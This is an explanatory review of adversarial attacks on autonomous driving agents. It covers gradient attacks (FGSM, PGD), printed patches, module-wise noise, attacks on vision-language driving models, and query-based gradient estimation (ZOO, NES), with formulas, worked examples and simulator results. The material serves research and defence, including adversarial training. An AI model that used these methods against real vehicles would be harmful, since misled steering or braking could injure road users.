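# White-box, query-based and transfer-based adversarial attacks on driving agents and their practical limits

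## What a driving agent is and what an attacker can know about it

A driving agent is the system that turns camera images and other sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. It consists of one or more trained neural networks and the ordinary software around them. An adversarial attack on a driving agent is a change to what the agent senses, computed to make it drive badly. The change can be a pattern spread over a camera image, too faint for a person to notice, or a printed pattern on the road that anyone can see.

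Research on adversarial attacks grew out of image classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces the modern methods to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that fool a classifier. A gradient here gives, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

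An attacker can compute changes to a driving agent's inputs in three ways. A white-box attack uses the target model's gradients, which requires a copy of its weights. A query-based attack sends many inputs to the target and learns from the outputs, which takes time while the car keeps moving. A transfer attack computes the changes on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker has, and becomes less effective the more the surrogate's driving differs from the target's.

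### From one camera frame to the next

Much of the experimental work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Many of the agents come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition started in 2019 in which agents drive set routes through a common interface. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the nine Leaderboard agents with open code and finds that they share a general structure.

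A frame starts in a colour camera, which all nine agents use. Three add LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and most also receive GPS target points along the route or a coarse instruction such as "Turn Right". The learned model takes these inputs and, in three of the nine agents, goes straight to commands: a steering value between −1 and 1, a throttle value and a brake value. The other six predict waypoints, a short list of positions that the car should pass through next, whose spacing also encodes the intended speed. (One of the six, TCP, predicts commands as well.)

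A PID controller converts the waypoints into steering and throttle commands by correcting for the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Some agents also have hand-written rules. For example, TCP and another agent, NEAT, steer towards the next GPS target instead if the waypoints point too far away from it. The car then moves, the camera takes its next picture from the new position, and the loop repeats. In the simulations in *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), this happens every 0.05 seconds.

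An attacker who alters the image controls the first stage of the driving agent. Whether the resulting error changes how the car moves depends on later stages, which the attacker may know nothing about.

The length of the chain depends on the design. A modular agent splits the job into parts that engineers build separately. One module finds and labels objects, another locates the car, and others predict how traffic will move, plan a path and follow it. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two software platforms that research teams use to build self-driving vehicles, are modular. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) described modular design as the norm among real autonomous vehicles at the time.

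An end-to-end agent learns the whole mapping from sensor data to waypoints or commands. The simplest example is the NVIDIA network that Wu and colleagues attack, which takes one front-camera image and outputs one steering value. The more complex TransFuser (2023) predicts waypoints from camera images and a LiDAR view from above. It combines these inputs using Transformer layers, which let every part of the input influence how the network processes every other part.

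The newest agents build on vision-language models, which process images and text together. In SimLingo, an image encoder splits the camera image into tiles, converts them into the same kind of numerical tokens a language model uses for words, and passes them to the language model Qwen2, which determines what the car should do.

Researchers apply these labels inconsistently. Sahu and colleagues count TransFuser as end-to-end, while *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) places it among "specialized modular architectures" and contrasts it with SimLingo. For studying attacks, the end-to-end label fits TransFuser better, because gradients flow unbroken from the predicted waypoints back to each pixel. In a stack like Apollo, the attacker has to fool one module and rely on the others to pass the error on.

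### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for what the agent observes, π for its policy (the mapping from what it observes to what it does) and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

> maximise L(π(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the output moves the way the attacker wants, and ε is the budget. Yan and Yin (2025) set out the same constrained problem for classifiers in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a small change to many.

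A patch is constrained differently. It is a visible pattern whose pixels may take any colour, but only within one area of the scene. Wong and colleagues assume that no human is supervising the drive, so they do not require their patches to be inconspicuous. Their penalty terms instead include one for colours that a printer cannot produce and one for abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

Choosing L takes more thought for a driving agent than for a classifier. A classifier that reads a handwritten 3 as a 7 has failed, but a steering value that moves from 1.00 to 0.99, an example from Wu and colleagues, produces practically the same turn. They therefore count an attack as successful only if it moves the steering further than random noise would. While the car is driving, no human has steered the same frame to provide a correct answer, so they compare against the agent's own unattacked output.

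The loss can be very simple. Wu and colleagues maximise the steering value to push the car right and its negative to push it left. For patches meant to stop the car, Wong and colleagues minimise 1 − b, where b is the braking value, if the agent outputs commands. If it outputs waypoints, they minimise the sum of the waypoints' squared distances from the car, which is zero when the agent plans to stay where it is. For steering attacks, they choose a target speed and angle and minimise the weighted squared distance from both.

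All of these are targeted attacks, which aim to cause a particular wrong behaviour. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong behaviour. Zeng and colleagues, for example, require only that the planned trajectory differ by more than a set threshold from the one planned without the attack.

A single wrong command may not cause a crash. At 20 steps per second it lasts 0.05 seconds, in which a car at 36 km/h travels half a metre, and the agent may be able to correct itself on the next clean frame. But a small drift can also give the camera an unfamiliar view, which leads to a worse command and a larger drift. One wrong output is therefore weak evidence about whether an attack will cause a crash. Sahu and colleagues define an attack over the whole drive, as a mapping that perturbs every observation xₜ so that the resulting sequence of commands disrupts safe driving.

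Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, could not avoid the issue, because they painted black lines on a simulated road. A painted line stays in view for many frames and looks different in each. A crash is also a poor quantity to optimise: it happens or it doesn't, and a near miss gives no hint of how to adjust the lines. They tried three substitutes, each computed over all the frames in which the painted stretch is visible:

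- the sum of the steering angles;
- the summed absolute difference between those angles and the angles of a run without lines;
- the distance between the path the car took and the path of the run without lines.

Only the sum of steering angles lets the attacker choose the side on which the car leaves its lane, because the others measure how far the car strays but not in which direction.

### What the attacker knows

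In the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its training data, architecture and any defences. They call this a very strong assumption but justify it as a test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

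Black-box attacks depend heavily on whether the attacker can query the model. An attacker with query access sees either the model's confidence scores (a score-based attack) or only its final label (a decision-based attack). Both terms come from classification, and neither neatly fits a driving agent, which returns a steering value or a path. The attacker can see small effects in a continuous number that a label alone would hide. An attacker who cannot send queries can only compute the perturbation on a surrogate or apply a ready-made disturbance such as blur. Sahu and colleagues study this restricted setting.

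Papers use the labels loosely, so it is worth checking what access each attacker has. Wu and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who learns about the model only by querying it, which excludes attackers who cannot query it at all. Zeng and colleagues call their attack gray-box because the attacker lacks the weights of the part that plans the trajectory. But the attacker computes gradients through the Transformer backbone, the part that first processes the image, and so has white-box access to that component. Their claim that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer applies to their transfer tests, where they make images on one agent and try them on another, but not to their main results.

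Wong and colleagues call their attacker white-box because the attacker has downloaded the weights of the model that reads the camera. But the attacker has no access to the controller, the GPS rules or the other sensors, and so has only partial knowledge of the whole driving agent. That gap matters because the controllers and rules sometimes overrode a model that the patch had already misled.

### When the attacker computes, and where the change enters

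What an attacker knows is one question, and when the attacker does the computing is another. Wu and colleagues built two white-box attacks on the same network that differ in just this respect. One works online, computing a fresh perturbation for each frame while the car drives. The other can work offline: it trains a single universal perturbation on a recorded drive and then adds the same pattern to every later frame, with no need for gradients, or even for the current image, at that point. (Wu and colleagues themselves use "offline" for attacks on recorded images, which is a statement about the test and not about the time of computing.)

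An attacker can change the driving agent's input digitally or physically. A digital attack alters the image data between the camera and the model. This gives the attacker control over every pixel, but only after breaking into the vehicle's software or data link. A physical attack puts something in the scene, such as a patch or a painted line, without tampering with the electronics. The patch or line then has to work from changing distances and angles, in any light, and through a camera the attacker does not control.

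Sahu and colleagues add attacks on the camera hardware, using sound waves to disturb an image stabiliser and blur the picture, or electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across it. They simulated both effects in software. Simulating physical attacks is common, and it makes them look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice. For example, Wong and colleagues tried to model how CARLA's daylight washed out the colours of their patches, then switched off the simulator's lighting on the patch.

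The following attacks show how freely these features combine.

| Attack | What the attacker has | When the attacker computes it | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, per frame | Weights and gradients | During the drive, for each frame | Camera data |
| Wu and colleagues, universal | Weights and gradients | Beforehand, from a recorded drive | Camera data |
| Wong and colleagues, patch | Weights of the camera model only | Beforehand | Object in the simulated scene |
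| Boloor and colleagues, lines | Results of repeated simulated drives | Beforehand | Simulated road surface |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gradients of the image backbone | During the drive, for one frame in ten | Camera data |
| Sahu and colleagues, blur | Nothing | No optimisation needed | Camera data, imitating sound waves |

### Recorded frames, simulated drives and the scores they yield

An open-loop test runs the agent on recorded frames. It is easy to run and repeat, but the agent's output for one frame has no effect on the next. In a closed-loop test, the agent drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. In the CARLA mode that Sahu and colleagues used, simulated time stops until the agent has responded, which cannot happen on a real road.

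For open-loop tests Zeng and colleagues use the mean trajectory shift, the average distance in metres between the waypoints that the agent M predicts from a clean frame x and from its attacked version x′:

> SHIFT = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ ‖M(xᵢ)ₜ − M(x′ᵢ)ₜ‖₂

The inner average is over the T waypoints of one prediction, and the outer average is over the N frames. They also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that cause a collision, a departure from the road or a lane deviation beyond a threshold. Boloor and colleagues count an attack as successful if the car veers into the wrong lane or off the road, while Wong and colleagues use the failures that the Leaderboard records. The same success rate can therefore refer to quite different events in different studies.

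Closed-loop tests also measure route completion, the percentage of the route that the agent covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time. On its own, route completion is a misleading measure of harm. Zeng and colleagues tested six attacks on SimLingo, using both recorded frames and ten simulated routes. The three attacks with the lowest success rates on recorded daytime frames (32%, 60% and 71%) led to the lowest route completion (0%, 5% and 11%).

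NCF, a colour-shifting attack, was at the bottom of the first list and the top of the second. It made the car stand still on all ten routes, without any collisions. Under Zeng and colleagues' own attack, the car completed 17% of the route on average and had the highest off-road rate of the six attacks, 40%. Standing still is a failure, but few people would call it more dangerous than driving off the road.

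The Leaderboard's main measure, the driving score, is meant to capture both kinds of failure. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines it as route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient. Sahu and colleagues list the coefficients as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that finishes its route after hitting one car and running one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

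When Sahu and colleagues blurred one frame in eleven, roughly two per second, TransFuser still finished its 1,130-metre route. Its average distance from the lane centre was 0.22 metres, compared with 0.23 without the attack, so measuring lane-keeping alone would not have revealed the attack's effect. But its driving score fell from 100 to 36, which is the score that two collisions with vehicles produce.

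The same study also shows how imprecise such scores are. InterFuser, a more cautious agent with a built-in safety controller, scored 74 on that route with no attack because it drove so slowly that it ran out of time. It scored 100 under medium electromagnetic interference on every frame. The higher score doesn't show that interference improves driving, because one route is a small sample and a single collision or timeout changes the score by tens of points. Large drops, such as TransFuser's fall to 0.13 when the blur covered every frame, are stronger evidence of an attack's effect.

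Driving scores also depend on the version of CARLA's rules. In version 1.0, which both Wong and Sahu and their colleagues used, each infraction multiplied the penalty, so an agent could score higher by stopping early than by driving on and risking another infraction. CARLA has since replaced this exponential penalty with a linear one to remove that incentive, so scores from version 1.0 are not directly comparable with scores under the newer rules.

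## White-box attacks from the agent's own gradients

Training a neural network involves computing how its error depends on each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. A white-box attack runs almost the same computation, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the software that trained the agent can usually compute it.

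### One step along the sign of the gradient

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start from a linear model. Suppose the steering value is s = w·x, where x lists the pixel values and w lists their weights. A perturbation δ then changes s by w·δ, the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. If every δᵢ must stay between −ε and ε, each term is largest when δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). The total shift is then ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

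A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, let the average |w| be 0.0001, and allow a budget of 4/255. The shift is then

> (4/255) × 0.0001 × 150,528 ≈ 0.24

on a steering scale from −1 to 1. On average, each value contributes less than two millionths, but all the contributions point the same way. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this property. If the weights are all equally large and the signs of δ are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.0006.

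A real network isn't linear, but close to a given image it behaves roughly as if it were, with the gradient of the loss in the place of w. This gives the FGSM formula:

> δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(π(x)))

Wu and colleagues applied it to the NVIDIA steering network and averaged the change in steering over 800 attacks. Changing each pixel value by 1, up or down according to the gradient's sign, moved the steering by 0.48, compared with 0.002 when the signs were random. Even an attack of strength 0.1 moved the steering further (0.14) than random noise of strength 8 (0.03).

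Their measurements also show that the linear approximation fails at larger attack strengths. In a linear model, ten times the strength gives ten times the shift, but going from a strength of 0.1 to 1 raised the shift only 3.3 times. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, finding significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a large step.

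### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

> δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇ L(π(x + δₖ))) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any δ outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each value to between −ε and ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

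The benefit of extra steps depends on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested both methods on two models that answer questions about driving scenes. They scored the answers with a weighted average of language metrics and ratings by a GPT model. On DriveLM, FGSM lowered the score from 56.6 to 56.0, while PGD lowered it to 42.5. On Dolphins, FGSM raised the score from 42.6 to 43.6, while PGD lowered it to 33.6. One step was enough against Wu and colleagues' steering network but had almost no effect on these larger models. The extra steps make the attack slower, since fifty steps need about fifty times the computation of one.

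The choice of norm can make PGD look weaker than it is. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RobustE2E*, ranked PGD with an ℓ2 budget as the weakest of six white-box attacks on driving models, but they set the budget to 0.2 under every norm. In an image of 150,528 values, changing each value by 0.2 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 78, so the ℓ∞ attacks could change the image far more, which mostly explains the ranking.

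### Choosing the loss

FGSM and PGD work with any loss that has a gradient. Wu and colleagues used the steering value as the loss, which pushes the car as far as possible to one side. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) aimed for a fixed deviation in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, minimising the distance between the attacked output and a target 0.3 above the clean output. Both losses also work for speed if the agent outputs throttle or acceleration. For an agent that plans waypoints, the attacker can maximise the trajectory shift that Zeng and colleagues use as a score, computed on a single frame.

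When δ is zero, the two plans coincide, so this loss is at its minimum and its gradient gives no direction to move in. An attacker can avoid this by starting from a random δ, or by comparing the attacked plan with the path a human driver took, though the second option requires recorded data.

In an agent with several stages, the attacker also has to decide which stage's error to maximise. Jiang and colleagues studied this on UniAD, a network whose jointly trained stages track road users, map the road, forecast how others will move and plan a path. They injected noise at one stage at a time, computing it from either the loss of a neighbouring task or the planning loss. Noise from the task losses added an average of 2.32 metres of error to the motion forecasts, compared with 0.19 metres for noise from the planning loss. But the planning loss did more harm to the final plan.

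### Steering networks and what replaced them

Most early white-box attacks on driving targeted small networks that turn one camera image into one steering value. The network Wu and colleagues attacked had about 2.9 million weights. Deng and colleagues attacked three steering networks trained on real road images from the Udacity dataset, and counted a change of more than 0.3 in the steering value as a success. Four of their five attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average, while an iterated FGSM succeeded 36% of the time. That gap is weak evidence about gradient-sign methods in general, because the iterated FGSM took five steps with a size parameter of 0.01, whereas one of the stronger attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

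These results are now mainly of historical interest. Sahu and colleagues object that the driving models were simple, and that Deng and colleagues counted steering errors without checking whether they would lead to a traffic violation. Driving agents have also changed. Zeng and colleagues describe two dominant designs: networks with specialised modules, and vision-language-action models, which extend a vision-language model to produce driving actions. Both are still differentiable from output to pixels, or nearly so, so FGSM and PGD can still be used against them, but the success rates measured on steering networks no longer apply.

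### Why one fixed pattern is harder to find

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, compute a new perturbation for each frame. A printed patch can't change from frame to frame, and neither can a universal perturbation computed beforehand.

A fixed pattern can never do better than the best perturbation for each frame, because an attacker who chooses a new perturbation every frame could always reuse the fixed one. In the linear example, suppose two frames have weights of the same magnitude, but half of the weights have opposite signs in the two frames. Any change to those pixels helps the attack in one frame and hurts it equally in the other. Only the remaining half contribute, so the average shift falls from 0.24 to 0.12. It falls further as more of the weights differ in sign.

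Wu and colleagues found that a fixed perturbation moved the steering less than a new one computed for each frame. At strength 1, the fixed perturbation moved it by 0.11 and the per-frame one by 0.48. At strength 8, the figures were 0.13 and 2.45. They explain that a stronger fixed pattern raises the steering output for some frames and lowers it for others. Their algorithm probably contributed too. It updates the pattern only on frames where the car isn't yet steering towards the chosen side, so it does nothing to increase the steering on the rest.

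A fixed pattern can still make an agent drive much worse. Jiang and colleagues used PGD to compute universal noise from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore. They added the noise to the camera images of ST-P3, an end-to-end agent driving in CARLA. Its average driving score over six experiments fell from 88 to 30.

For a patch, the appearance of the pattern changes too, as the car approaches and the angle and light vary. Expectation over transformation (EOT) builds this variation into the loss. Write p for the patch and t for one set of viewing conditions, drawn from a range T that the attacker expects. A rendering function A places the patch in the scene x as it would look under those conditions. The attacker then solves

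> maximise over p: E over t in T of L(π(A(x, p, t)))

At each step, the attacker samples several sets of conditions from T, renders the patch under each, and averages the gradients with respect to the patch. The rendering function must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass from the agent's output back to the patch's colours. A pattern that works from only one distance scores badly on average, so the search moves towards patterns that work from many distances. The patch may still fail under conditions that the attacker left out of T.

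In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to make a single roadside sign that would mislead a steering network in every frame as the car drove past, which they called the "one-to-many" challenge. For each frame of a 20-frame clip, they located the four corners of the original sign, mapped their own sign onto that area and computed the steering error. A generator network produced the sign, and a second network penalised it for looking different from the original. The best result was an average steering error of 21.85° in digital tests and 19.17° with a printed sign.

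The sign covered little of the image. In one scene it grew from 21 by 22 pixels to 41 by 49 in a frame of 455 by 256, or from 0.4% to 1.7% of the picture. In the linear example, a patch that covers 1% of the image controls about 1,505 values. Moving each of them across the whole colour range would shift the steering by at most 0.15. A patch makes up for its small area with large changes in colour, but a sign that has to resemble the original can't change colour as much.

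### Attacking steering and speed together

A car that steers wrongly while braking is less dangerous than one that steers wrongly while accelerating, but early attacks mostly ignored speed. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *UniAda*, computed one perturbation per video that changes both. For each control i, they minimise the loss

> Lᵢ = (1/β) exp( −dᵢ · (change in output i) / β )

summed over all the frames. The direction dᵢ is +1 or −1 and β, which they set to 2, controls how sharply the loss falls. The exponential suits a fixed perturbation, because frames that have already moved a long way in the chosen direction contribute little to the gradient. The search concentrates on frames that have barely moved or have moved the wrong way.

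When an attack adds the steering and speed losses together, a loss that is much easier to reduce can dominate the search. UniAda therefore adjusts the weights during the search, giving more weight to the loss that has fallen less from its starting value. In one video of a car stopping behind a black car, the speed error grew quickly at first while the steering error barely changed. UniAda shifted weight to steering, and the two weights settled after about 600 steps.

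Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested the method on 14 short videos, seven from CARLA and seven from real roads. On the CARLA videos they attacked CILRS and CILR, two networks that imitate recorded driving, with a budget of 2 out of 255. On the real-road videos they attacked MotionTransformer, which also takes in optical flow (the apparent motion between frames), with a budget of 5. The attacker wanted the car to steer right and speed up. The table gives the average errors, with the acceleration output converted into km/h.

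| Target | UniAda | Same attack, equal weights | FGSM, new for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2°, 22.3 km/h | 22.2°, 21.9 km/h | 1.0°, 10.8 km/h |
| CILR | 25.6°, 19.6 km/h | 22.6°, 17.4 km/h | 0.7°, 7.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 3.5°, 11.0 km/h | 3.1°, 1.1 km/h | 1.1°, −0.4 km/h |

The adaptive weights helped most where one control lagged behind the other, as steering did on CILRS and speed did on MotionTransformer. Steering errors were much smaller on MotionTransformer, possibly because the attack altered only the colour images and left the model's second input, optical flow, unchanged.

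UniAda's fixed perturbation did far better than FGSM's new one for each frame, but UniAda made 250 passes through each video while FGSM took one step. Because the searches differed so much in thoroughness, the result doesn't refute the argument that fixed patterns are harder. UniAda also caused a larger steering error on CILRS than the same method aimed at steering alone (29.2° against 23.7°). The steering-only search must have missed a better solution, since the joint perturbation was available to it too. Adding the speed objective seems to have helped the search out of a poor solution.

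Calling the perturbations "universal" also overstates the result. Zhang, Keung and colleagues computed each perturbation on the 15 to 66 frames of one video and measured the errors on those same frames. An attacker wouldn't have the frames of a real drive in advance. The perturbations transferred only weakly from CILRS to CILR, although the two networks are closely related.

### Injecting noise between modules

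Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, gave the attacker access to the inside of the driving network UniAD. The attack adds noise to the camera images and to four of the signals, or lists of numbers, that UniAD's stages pass to each other. These four signals describe the tracked road users, the map of road markings, the predicted movements of others and the car's own intended movement. The attack leaves out the map of occupied space, which UniAD uses only in a final, non-differentiable correction of the path.

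The attack starts with random noise at all five points and runs the network until it produces a plan. It then adds up the losses of the five tasks (tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning), subtracts a penalty for the size of the noise, and updates the noise at all five points together with PGD steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps on each batch of the nuScenes validation data.

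Without an attack, UniAD's planned path was on average 1.09 metres from the human driver's, and it led to a collision in 0.32% of cases. Adding the same perturbation to every image raised the average distance to 1.31 metres, and computing a different one for each image raised it to 2.90 metres. The module-wise attack raised it to 5.37 metres and the collision rate to 4.33%.

The extra damage isn't surprising, since the attacker can add noise at five points instead of one. The limit on the internal noise is also hard to interpret. A limit on pixel changes keeps an image looking normal, but people don't see the internal signals, and Jiang and colleagues admit that there is no empirical guideline for how large such noise may be. An attacker who could write to the network's memory during a drive could also replace the finished plan. The attack is more useful to a developer for finding where errors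 build up inside UniAD than for judging what an outsider could do to it.

### Surviving new frames and new wording

With vision-language models, the wording of the instruction also varies. The same image may come with "turn left at the intersection" or "turn left ahead", and a perturbation tuned to one may fail with the other. ADvLM, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed for these models, applies the idea behind EOT to wording as well as viewpoint. Its loss is the negative log-probability of a particular wrong answer, summed over rewordings of the instruction and altered views of the scene.

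ADvLM gets its rewordings from GPT-4V, keeping the variants of each instruction whose meaning stays stable. To save computation, it optimises over a few frames of each video. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the one on which the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) differs most from its attention on the frames already chosen. Six frames worked best for Dolphins, and using more weakened the attack. PGD then finds one perturbation for the whole sequence in 50 steps, with a budget of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25/255, roughly three times the common budget of 8/255.

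With one standard instruction per scene, ADvLM did only slightly better than plain PGD. It lowered DriveLM's score by 17.0 points, compared with 14.1 for PGD, and Dolphins scored 33.0 under ADvLM and 33.6 under PGD. ADvLM's advantage was clearer when the testers averaged over five wordings per scene, which shrank PGD's effect on DriveLM to 1.7 points and ADvLM's to 6.6. Both attacks lost more than half of their effect on DriveLM, so wording is a real obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know the instruction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ADvLM stays highly effective under rewording.

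In closed-loop tests in CARLA, they attacked LMDrive, an agent that follows natural-language instructions. Their attack raised the vehicle collision measure from 0.83 to 2.95, compared with 1.45 under PGD, but the two attacks drove the agent off the road about equally often. They also ran Dolphins on a small self-driving vehicle with the instruction "go straight" and added the noise digitally to its camera images. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs with the attack and in none of ten without it.

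### Would an attacker have the weights?

The usual objection to these attacks is that a real attacker wouldn't have the target's weights. Sahu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming complete access, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, call the black-box setting "more practical". In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the success rate fell to an average of 4% when the attacker lacked the model's details, and they advise developers to keep those details secret.

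The objection fails for many research agents because their weights are public. Zhang, Keung and colleagues, for example, downloaded the weights for all three of their targets. Comma.ai also publishes the code of openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in ordinary cars. A manufacturer that keeps its weights secret still has to put a copy in every car it sells, and an owner can spend as long as they like examining the car's computer. But encryption can make that copy very hard to read, and none of the attacks in this section began by extracting a model from a commercial car.

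The attacker may also have white-box access because they have already broken into the vehicle. Wu and colleagues injected their perturbations through a known weakness in the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots, and an intruder with that much access might well be able to copy the model. But the same intruder could perhaps send false steering commands without computing any gradients. Perturbing the image makes sense mainly for someone who can reach only the camera data, or who wants the failure to look like the model's own mistake. White-box access is easier to justify for a patch, because the attacker needs the weights only while designing it and never has to touch the target car.

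Obtaining the weights once may not be enough. Deng and colleagues note that manufacturers can update driving models remotely. After an update, the attacker has only the old version, so the white-box attack becomes a transfer attack. If the architecture is undisclosed, the attacker can do little with the weights before working out how they fit together. Even a complete copy of the vision model leaves out the controllers and rules that sometimes overrode it in Wong and colleagues' tests. White-box access is a reasonable assumption for open agents and for a patient attacker who prepares a patch against one known software version, but a poor one for a closed fleet with frequent updates.

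None of this matters to developers, who have the weights of their own agents and can use white-box attacks to look for the worst case. They can also train against them. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ to

> minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(π_θ(x + δ)) ]

where L is now the ordinary training loss and FGSM or PGD supplies the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM in this way on a classifier of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, brought the approach to end-to-end driving models, which they say no earlier study had done. The protection may be narrow: on Deng and colleagues' steering networks, adversarial training reduced the success of only two of the five attacks.

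A white-box test can prove that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. For example, Dolphins would have looked robust if tested only with FGSM.

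## Query-based attacks from the agent's answers alone

An attacker without the weights can't compute a gradient, but may still be able to run the agent on chosen inputs and record its outputs. If raising one pixel value slightly makes the agent steer further right, the attacker has learned something about the gradient at that pixel. Query-based attacks collect many such measurements. The number of queries they need depends on how much information each output provides and how many values the attacker is trying to set.

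### One pixel value at a time

The most direct method is finite differences, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used in *ZOO* to attack image classifiers. The attacker raises pixel value i by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two results:

> gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else, and L(x) is the loss the attacker computes from the agent's output on x. Each value takes two queries. The classifier Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients.

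ZOO estimates the gradient for 128 values at a time and updates them immediately, rather than computing the full gradient first. It searches over a 32-by-32-pixel noise image and enlarges the result to full size, so it has to set 3,072 values instead of 268,203. When progress stalls, it switches to a finer grid and samples most often from the regions where the noise has already changed most. The estimates don't need to be precise, since even FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

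A driving agent is in one respect an easier target than a classifier, because its steering value changes smoothly. A well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class, so Chen and colleagues had to take logarithms to detect changes in the others. But the changes in steering are tiny. In the linear example from the previous section, where the average weight is 0.0001, changing one pixel value by one of its 255 steps changes the steering by about 0.0000004. The attacker would see no change if the agent rounded its output to four decimals.

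### Random directions

Changing every pixel at once has a larger effect. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising without gradients. It estimates the gradient as

> ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ( L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ) / 2σ ] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction, an image-sized list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The number σ sets how far the attacker moves along each direction, and n is the number of directions. The term in square brackets is the slope of the loss along uᵢ, so directions in which the loss changes quickly get more weight.

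One iteration against a steering agent, with σ = 0.001, goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws u₁ and queries the agent on x + σu₁ and x − σu₁. Suppose the steering values are 0.10004 and 0.09996. The slope is 0.00008 / 0.002 = 0.04.
2. The attacker draws u₂ and gets 0.09999 and 0.10001, a slope of −0.01.
3. After n directions, the attacker multiplies each uᵢ by its slope and averages the results: (0.04·u₁ − 0.01·u₂ + …) / n.
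4. The attacker takes a PGD step along the sign of this average, clips the perturbation to the budget, and starts again from the new image.

The answers differ only in the fifth decimal place. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is a quarter of the smallest change that an 8-bit image can represent, so an attacker who has to submit image files would need a larger σ.

### Why the number of pixels sets the cost

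Ilyas and colleagues describe the NES estimate as a projection of the true gradient onto the random directions. That makes it possible to work out how good the estimate is. In a space of d dimensions, n random directions span an n-dimensional slice. No dimension is special, so the slice contains on average a share n/d of the gradient's squared length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

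> √(n/d)

as long as n is much smaller than d. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. Twenty directions, or 40 queries, on an image of 150,528 values give √(20/150,528), or about 0.012.

In the linear example, an estimate this poor has the right sign for about 50.5% of the pixel values. A step that uses the whole budget of 4/255 shifts the steering by about 0.002, compared with 0.24 for the true gradient and 0.0006 for random noise. Four times as many queries only double the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, so reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 1,500 directions, or 3,000 queries.

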